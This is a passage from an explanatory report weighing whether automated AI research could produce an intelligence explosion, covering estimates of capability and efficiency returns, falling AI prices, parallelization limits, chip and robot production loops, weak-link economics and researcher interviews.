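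|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above one (an explosion) | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. In 37 per cent, capability rose fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not, while the reverse happened in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

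The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is sturdier than the capability figure, which rests on some strong assumptions. The estimate of k comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. The model also assumes that AI can do every task below its horizon and none above it, whereas agents inside OpenAI apparently fail many 15-minute tasks and finish some that take hours. There is still a good deal of room for error, because with the other inputs unchanged, r_C would fall below one only if time horizons took more than about 15 months to double, and Tadepalli uses METR's figure of about 4.3 months (131 days).

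Efficiency has no such margin, and its growth rate alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the slowest fifth of simulations, ranked by efficiency growth, produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest comes from retraining old model designs and counting only the improvements that help equally at every scale. Leaving it out would raise r_E to about 1.26, giving efficiency much more margin.

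The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or the cost of training a better AI can't slow progress. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient one, which leaves out the route to an explosion that the AI 2027 forecast emphasises. Tadepalli also had to combine staff growth measured since late 2022 with inference efficiency measured only from April 2024 to November 2025. The result is best read as a test of whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration if the other inputs allowed it.

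### How fast the price is falling

Efficiency growth matters a great deal, but published figures for the price of AI disagree widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, scored 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

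The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't increase the number of AI researchers a developer can run on its own chips.

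An earlier Epoch AI study, from March 2025, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall for leading models. The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell only about 2.1-fold a year. The last column of the table shows how long a 100-fold fall would take at each rate.

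| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price of reaching a fixed score, six benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed score, leading models | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 6.3 years |

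Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gains much more than the average posted price suggests. Estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly rate of price decline changed by 0.49 in logarithms, two-thirds of the original estimate.

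None of these figures can be used directly in Tadepalli's model, because prices also fall when chips improve, when sellers accept lower margins, and when developers spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that, with hardware gains excluded, better methods cut the cost about 3-fold a year for openly available models. Tadepalli's highest estimate of efficiency growth comes from this figure. Wrongly counting the entire price fall as efficiency would give an r_E near 3 with Roodman and Bye's rate and 0.85 with Zhu's. An AI company could narrow this range considerably by reporting, year by year, how much computing power its models need to complete the same set of research tasks.

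### Why bills rise while prices fall

In early 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculates these figures at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs are lower. At $100 an hour, a person would cost $800 for an eight-hour day, so at customer prices the median researcher's agents already cost about three-quarters as much as another person.

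Prices were falling over the same months. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the effective price businesses paid for tokens had dropped since 1 August by 38 per cent at OpenAI and 22 per cent at Anthropic. Spending can still rise if usage grows faster than prices fall. For example, if the price halves while spending quadruples, usage has grown eightfold.

One cause is that newer models use more tokens per task. Zhu finds that this number grew faster with reasoning models than the price of a token declined, so the price of a completed task stopped falling. People also run more agents at once. According to OpenAI, by June 2026 the heaviest 1 per cent of its internal users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Better models also make more jobs worth handing over. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that median spending stayed near $150 a day from June into July,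 then rose to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

If that guess is right, an improvement in ability set off the rise, and lower prices only made it affordable. This fits Tadepalli's claim that the two work together. If so, the AI workforce will also grow more slowly than prices fall, because companies will spend some of the savings on making each AI worker think harder. That may be a loss for some kinds of work, but one well-considered answer may be worth more than a hundred quick ones when a research decision commits thousands of chips.

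### Can a million researchers work at once?

Even if inference became almost free, many of the extra AI copies might duplicate others' work. Tadepalli's λ accounts for some of this duplication. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as much research effort speeds up progress only 63-fold. But each further thousandfold increase in effort would speed up progress by another factor of 63, without limit.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this can't be right. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Hiring more of today's engineers, no matter how many, won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and a large gain usually takes several rounds.

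AI research has similar limits. A training run consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. A million researchers are also useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Today's models are poor at coming up with different plans because copies of the same model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

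Trammell therefore extends the standard model to include "parallelization technology", which is anything that lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include software for coordinating teams of agents and simulators accurate enough to replace slow physical tests. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the most that current tools can make use of.

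If the tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only at an ordinary exponential rate, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. The conditions r_E > 1 and r_C > 1 would then no longer be enough for an explosion.

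AI researchers have some advantages over people here. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know and immediately read their code and experiment logs, whereas a new employee needs months of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Developers may also learn to make copies that differ more in how they think than people do. AI researchers can also become more intelligent, which would speed up progress even if a laboratory had no use for more of them.

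Nobody has measured the ceiling. We can learn little about it from past growth in research staff because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can work together before they start duplicating one another's work.

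## The case for robots and automated chip production

Until someone builds more chips, each AI researcher a company adds has to share the company's existing chips. Better software gets more work out of each chip, but people who see hardware as the bottleneck expect those gains to shrink as good ideas run out. On this view, AI progress will keep accelerating only if AI can also design better chips and build and run the factories that make them.

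Recent history gives the view some support. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts recent growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year and gains from better algorithms at threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore contributed about 57 per cent of the combined gain. Some of the growth in compute came from companies spending more, but chipmakers still had to manufacture the chips.

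### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the better AI then improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and manufacturing processes, and AI running on the new chips continues the work. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories, and the extra chips support better AI, which designs better robots. The table gives estimates from Davidson and colleagues, who call them very rough. The odds don't account for regulation or conflict.

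| Loop | What AI must automate | Time for one turn | Chance the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model; less for improvements made after training | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | All research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many months to make the chips in quantity | 65% | About a million-fold |
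| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a new factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold |

Factories can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but at first the new chips are a tiny part of the world's stock. Since that stock doubles about every seven months, a new design would take about seven months to make up half of it, even if every factory switched at once.

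The last column measures how much effective compute could grow. For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI as good as a top human expert takes 10^29 arithmetic operations to train, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore save a factor of 100,000, and they guess that a further factor of ten million might be possible. Chips could improve about a hundredfold with today's basic technology, and a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Energy limits chip production, which could expand 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth and another billion-fold using all the Sun's output. For comparison, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

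The loops can also accelerate in combination even if none would alone. Suppose that every doubling of cumulative research yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power per chip. Neither figure reaches one, so neither loop accelerates by itself. But the AI workforce benefits from both, so doubling the research in both fields gives 1.2 doublings of the workforce, a 2.3-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 per cent for all three loops.

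### Where robots come in

Robots would speed up the software loop only slightly, because an AI company's experiments run on chips it already has. If physical work such as replacing failed machines took up 2 per cent of a project's time, robots that did this work instantly would make the project about 2 per cent faster.

Chip research needs more physical work. AI can design and simulate a circuit, but testing a new material or manufacturing step requires a laboratory. Experienced staff also teach much of the knowledge on the job, at companies that do not build AI, so AI developers have little data to train on. For a while, AI could compensate for the lack of robots by directing human technicians.

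Chip production is mostly physical work. People have to mine and transport the materials, construct the buildings, and install and maintain the equipment. New factories and data centres also need new power stations. If AI did all the planning but people still did the physical work, the number of available workers would limit how fast the stock of chips could grow.

Cheap robots would remove that limit. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that replaces one $30-an-hour worker at a time. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. Binder expects such robots to follow soon after AI that can do all human cognitive work. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

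If Binder is right, the same progress that automates research will also supply the control that robots lack, so robotics is not a separate bottleneck. Building the robots and factories would still take time.

### How fast an industry can copy itself

An economy run by robots can build its own workers, so its growth depends on how quickly its equipment can produce more equipment. Binder estimates this speed from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder assumes full automation but no other new technology.

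The technical version of the argument, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, arrives at a growth rate of 0.788 a year if factories run at emergency levels and the economy reinvests everything. At that rate, the existing equipment would take 1/0.788 = 1.27 years, or about 15 months, to produce an equal amount of new equipment. But the new machines also start producing machines, so the total doubles sooner:

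doubling time = ln 2 / 0.788 = 0.88 years, or 10.6 months.

Delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing. If all new equipment takes L years to start producing, a simple model gives a growth rate g that satisfies g × e^(gL) = 0.788.

| Delay before new equipment starts work | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 12.5 months |
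| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 22 months |

Even with a two-year delay for everything, the economy would double in less than two years. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months if only half its output were reinvested, and that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Better production methods could make growth much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, after allowing for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment.

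These rates apply once the economy has already shifted towards machinery, metals and energy. Today's economy has few robots and makes a lot of consumer goods, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again two years later. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. The time a sector needs to produce enough to replace its own equipment, including everything it buys from other sectors, limits how fast the whole economy can grow. If that took two years for power generation, the economy would need at least about 17 months to double.

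The stock of AI chips already doubles faster than this, because a small industry can draw workers, machines and electricity from the rest of the economy. Full automation would therefore let chip production keep growing after the industry had become too large to rely on the rest of the economy for these inputs, but would not necessarily make it grow faster than it does now.

Chip production may also be harder to expand than the average kind of manufacturing. One reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds it plausible that production of the most advanced chips will be the main bottleneck, because extra spending may not make up for the sector's complexity and long lead times. The reader still thinks this is unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. According to a reply, chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy can build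 more capacity to make up for the delays, though the calculation could be missing a chip bottleneck hidden within a larger sector. The concern is more serious for AI progress, which depends on advanced chips in particular. The machines that print these chips could remain scarce even in an economy that doubled its steel and trucks every year.

Physical production might eventually become much faster than these estimates suggest. Davidson and colleagues point out that a fruit fly population, and therefore its total brainpower, can double in about a day. However, fly brains cannot run arbitrary software, and general-purpose chips may take longer to make.

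### Research fields that speed one another up

Better software makes AI workers cheaper for chip designers as well as for AI companies, and better chips help both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds these links to a model of the whole economy. In the model, each field of research can speed up the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

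Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker there. This supports the hardware view, though it concerns chip designers and engineers more than robots.

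In one simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years. Close to the threshold, the same process could take many decades.

The 13 per cent figure is so low because, in the model, human tasks never become a hard limit. If AI does 20 per cent of the tasks in a research field, ten times as many AI workers raise the field's output about 1.6-fold, and another tenfold increase does the same. If the tasks are complements, each tenfold increase raises output by a smaller factor than the one before, and growth fades.

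Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive in that case if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's model gives a sense of how fast. With a fixed human staff and the model's central value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, each doubling of the ceiling on research capacity requires the share of tasks that only people can do to fall by about 24 per cent, for example from 50 per cent to 38, then 29, then 22. For capacity to double ever faster, each step would have to take less time than the last.

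Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so we don't know whether automation can keep up that pace. A few such tasks might not limit production much for a long time. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. But this requires work that people can learn quickly, and a lorry driver could not soon retrain as a specialist in chip-printing machines.

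### Chip design and robots in late 2026

AI already contributes to chip design. OpenAI reports improvements of up to about 14 per cent in a combined measure of power use, performance and chip area, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI on the Chinese site Huxiu. If a 14 per cent gain meant 14 per cent more computing power from every chip, it would equal about six weeks of recent growth in the world's chip stock. That is valuable to a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips, but the speed-up happens only once. A feedback loop would require AI to find further gains in each generation of chips, and factories would have to manufacture each generation. The survey concludes that people and engineering checks still dominate this work.

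Robots have begun to do simple jobs on real production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's model of the same name, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots from Apptronik used it to move metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the work took or the speed of the line.

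One failure in 25 is a lot for a factory. If that is the rate per bracket and a robot picks one bracket a minute, it will make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the robot notices and corrects its mistakes. The job is also far narrower than general factory work, since the robot handled known parts at a prepared station and did not have to repair or install machines.

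Laboratory results for the same model are more uneven. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed a toolbox lid 93 per cent of the time, up from zero for the earlier model. It took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 per cent of the time, up from zero. These are large gains, but the model still fails at sweeping too often to do a cleaner's job.

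General language models can now control robots, which is relevant to Binder's claim that robotics will follow from general AI progress. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could do general factory work, which involves far more than ten tasks and real machines that wear out.

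In an October 2026 simulation test, language models beat specialised robot-control systems at following instructions and understanding space, 新智元 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four leading models did worse than the best specialised system at complex manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was told to hold the handles.

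Progress since then has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into one index and finds that relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent. If the pace since September continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Robots are still slow and cannot reliably do most of the real-world tasks in the index. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and Playground has a commercial interest in the subject because it evaluates robot models for developers.

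### Could software get there first?

A software-driven acceleration could transform AI before robots build a chip factory. A company that trains a new model every three months can go through eight generations in the two years it might take to build a factory. If each generation doubled the efficiency of its software, the software would be 256 times as efficient before the new factory produced anything. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill agree that the software-driven acceleration will probably come first. Anyone who treated robot-run factories as the first warning sign could therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

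Defenders of the hardware view reply that a software-only acceleration may fade. In the earlier example of a fully automated laboratory with r = 0.75, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, progress would run at a quarter of its initial pace. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it further.

New chips could make up the difference. In the same example, a company could keep progress steady if its AI workforce had 26 per cent more chips after each doubling of software efficiency. If efficiency doubled every three months, the company would need 2.5 times as many chips each year, less than the 3.3-fold growth the industry already achieves with human workers. But if efficiency doubled every month, it would need 16 times as many chips each year. Automated chip production therefore matters most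 if software progress speeds up greatly and good ideas then begin to run out.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Software progress might never accelerate by itself, and AI progress would then speed up gradually as chip research and later chip factories became automated. Software might instead improve a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then stall until the factories caught up. Or it might improve at least a million-fold within months and produce AI capable enough to shorten the delays in chip research and construction, so that the hardware loops were driving progress before any slowdown became noticeable.

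The last possibility depends on how much factory construction time can be cut. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took 168 days, which suggests that robot crews working around the clock could finish a building in three to six months. The equipment may take longer, because the specialised machines that an advanced chip factory needs before it can open can have lead times of more than a year.

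## The case that no single capability is decisive

Some people think AI research is full of what economists call weak links, components that can each hold back the whole process. A chip factory that lacks one essential machine, for example, makes no chips, however many robots are ready to run it. On this view, progress will stay moderate and no single ability will suddenly accelerate it, because each improvement only brings research up against the next limit.

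Supporters of the gradual-acceleration view also reject the search for a turning point, but they expect AI progress to become much faster. They think many partial automations will each speed up the next, so nobody will be able to identify the month when the acceleration began.

### Why the scarcest task sets the pace

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people. They found that the tasks still left to people could hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

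*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates the first possibility with computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. It does calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

The size of the effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

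(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, which makes tasks strong complements. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

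They also find that most past growth came from giving machines new tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, productivity growth in the US private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. If the historical pattern continues, their model projects incomes in 2060 only 13 per cent higher than with no acceleration. If every industry automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would approach 10 per cent a year by 2040 and explode by about 2060, but only once the last weak links were gone.

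These dates are weak evidence about AI research, because they rest on slow historical rates of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of tasks that people do fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in 2023, or about 1.7 per cent a year. At Anthropic, the share of merged code that Claude did not write fell from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent in about 15 months. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection about the whole economy. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

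### A sceptic's case about AI companies

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applied the argument to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its work AI does at different levels of automation. Narayanan assumes for the sake of argument that AI will overcome its current weaknesses in creativity and judgement and do every task that anyone can specify. He argues that people would still do the "interstitial tasks", the essential work between the specified tasks that is hard to put into words, so even automating every specified task would cause no sudden jump in progress.

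Narayanan uses software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI reduces the work of building, but they argue that better models alone will not remove the other two parts.

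In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues that agents are good at improving a single score, but a model has to meet many goals at once. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He writes that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other skills. People also have to direct the agents, and while a researcher can keep three or four busy, few could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, with progress closer to linear than exponential.

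Nobody has a list of interstitial tasks, so if AI learns to do one, a sceptic can say that it was specifiable after all. Anthropic reports that Claude can now take an underspecified engineering problem and work out its own method, which many people would once have called interstitial work. Narayanan's view would be easier to test if he named tasks that he expects AI will still be unable to do in 2028.

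### When people move to the bottleneck

People who expect faster progress reply to the weak-link argument that researchers move their effort to whichever tasks are slowing them down. If AI takes over half of the work, each remaining task can have twice as many people. Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for this shift, but the formula above holds the effort on every other task fixed.

The table applies both assumptions to a research team, again with σ = 0.3. It shows the team's maximum output, relative to working without AI, if AI did part of the work instantly.

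| Share of the work AI does | Staff do not move | Staff move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

Progress stays moderate when half of research work is automated, even if all the researchers move to the remaining tasks. But when 99 per cent is automated, moving makes a hundredfold difference and allows an enormous speed-up despite the remaining weak links. The weak-link view therefore holds only if a large share of research is hard to automate or researchers cannot usefully switch to the tasks that are left.

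Some can switch easily. For example, an engineer who no longer writes code can review it or run more experiments. But if the scarce input is the intuition of a few exceptional researchers, as Lambert believes, a thousand former programmers may add little. The calculation also treats labour as the only input, so it ignores the possibility that a shortage of chips will hold everyone up.

### How hand-written code stopped being a weak link

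Writing code is the best example of a weak link that AI has largely removed from AI research. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code by hand. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. By 2026, the agents could pass hours of work to other agents. One employee said that year that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

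Coding gradually became less of a constraint, and the limit moved to reviewing code and choosing among ideas. The weak-link view predicts this shift. It also predicts that when one task speeds up sharply, total progress rises briefly and then levels off, while unfinished work piles up for the people who do the next task.

The gradual-acceleration view also predicts that work will pile up at the next bottleneck, but that AI will clear it sooner. The two views therefore differ most clearly on the time between one bottleneck and the next. If AI took two years to relieve the bottleneck in coding, one year for review and six months for choosing experiments, that would favour gradual acceleration. If each took longer than the last, that would favour the weak-link view. Anthropic's history loosely fits the first pattern, but it has only a few stages, and the company chose them itself.

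### How partial automations add up

Progress can become very fast without a visible threshold. Suppose, for example, that AI research consists of ten equal kinds of work, and automating each would take a year of research at today's speed. Once AI can do one kind, it finishes that work instantly, and people divide the remaining kinds among themselves.

The first automation takes 12 months. Research then goes 1.11 times as fast, so the second takes 10.8 months, and the third 9.6. After four years AI does half of the work and research goes twice as fast. Automating the other half takes 18 months, and the last of the ten kinds takes about five weeks, because by then research is going ten times as fast as it did at the start.

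Someone waiting for full automation would see it after five and a half years. By then, the last year and a half would have produced as much progress as five years at the original speed.

The outcome changes if the remaining work is harder to automate. If each kind of work takes 25 per cent more research to automate than the one before, the waits between them lengthen until AI does more than half of the work, and automating the second half takes more than six years instead of 18 months. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about how much harder each kind is than the last, which nobody has measured.

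Large gains are possible without full automation. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. It suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation either.

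### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about how they expected automation to unfold. They invited 182 researchers and held the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. Field and colleagues found researchers through published papers, conference workshops and recommendations from contacts and other participants.

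Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively.

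Scientists at leading companies disagreed about whether there would be a threshold. One expected a "bootstrapping level", reached when models can do things such as reliably rank their own answers, after which human time would stop limiting progress. Another objected to the "all or nothing" idea that something will suddenly work one day, and thought the change was "much more gradual" and already under way.

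The participants offered several explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company researchers had seen first-hand that earlier objections failed. But believers are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academic culture rewards criticism, and academics remember decades of broken promises about AI.

The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each opinion. Only one in seven invitees took part, and the sample was not random. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts by position on the main questions. The interviews took place before most of the coding gains of 2026, which may have changed some researchers' views.

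### Why new evidence may not settle it

Toner and colleagues found a similar divide at their July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One group expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, while the other expected slower progress that would level off when AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

Their report describes two ways in which people could remain essential. AI might automate some activities, such as coding, but never manage others, such as devising whole research programmes. Or the work might keep expanding, with each advance creating a need for a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. In the second case, progress could be very fast even though people remained essential.

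Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each group interprets the data through its own assumptions about how research works. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, people who expect an intelligence explosion will see each automated task as help with automating the next. Sceptics will reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so faster automation only means that progress will stall sooner. Both readings fit the data until progress either stops or takes off. Toner and colleagues therefore warn that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Participants still broadly agreed that one was possible and that preparation should begin now.

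Even a large measured speed-up may not settle whether AI progress will keep accelerating. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years' progress in one year. That estimate is consistent with an early stage of gradual acceleration, but also with a team that has automated half of its work and is approaching a ceiling.

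Part of the dispute is about numbers, however, and better data could narrow it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. Naam (2026), citing the same model in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, concludes that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. AI companies could help explain that gap by publishing how much each new AI model contributes to research.

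### What to put on a list of capabilities

Anyone who accepts the weak-link view should first monitor the work that people still do, because even a small advance there could matter a great deal. Benchmarks alone would miss some of this work, since nobody can write a test for a task that nobody can specify. AI could therefore pass every benchmark while research still depended on people. A record of how researchers spend their time would help identify the tasks that benchmarks miss.

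On the gradual-acceleration view, the danger is waiting too long for AI to acquire the final capability. Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder from engineering, through experiments and ideas, to strategy and leadership. They warn that clear evidence about the top of the ladder may arrive only shortly before full automation, and suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. Hiring figures could also lag, since a company might stop relying on its researchers before it stops employing them.

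Formal thresholds are difficult on either view. One forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. A scientist at an AI company thought a fixed threshold might be "not that big of a deal" when AI reached it. Someone drawing up a list of capabilities could allow for this by also recording how long each one took to become useful in real research and what people had to do next.

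## Whether diminishing returns or scarce computing power would stop the speed-up

If AI gains whichever ability it still lacks and takes over all of AI research, how long progress keeps speeding up will depend on how quickly good ideas get harder to find and whether a much larger workforce of AI researchers can keep learning from experiments run on the same chips. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about these two points, and there is little data on either.

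### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

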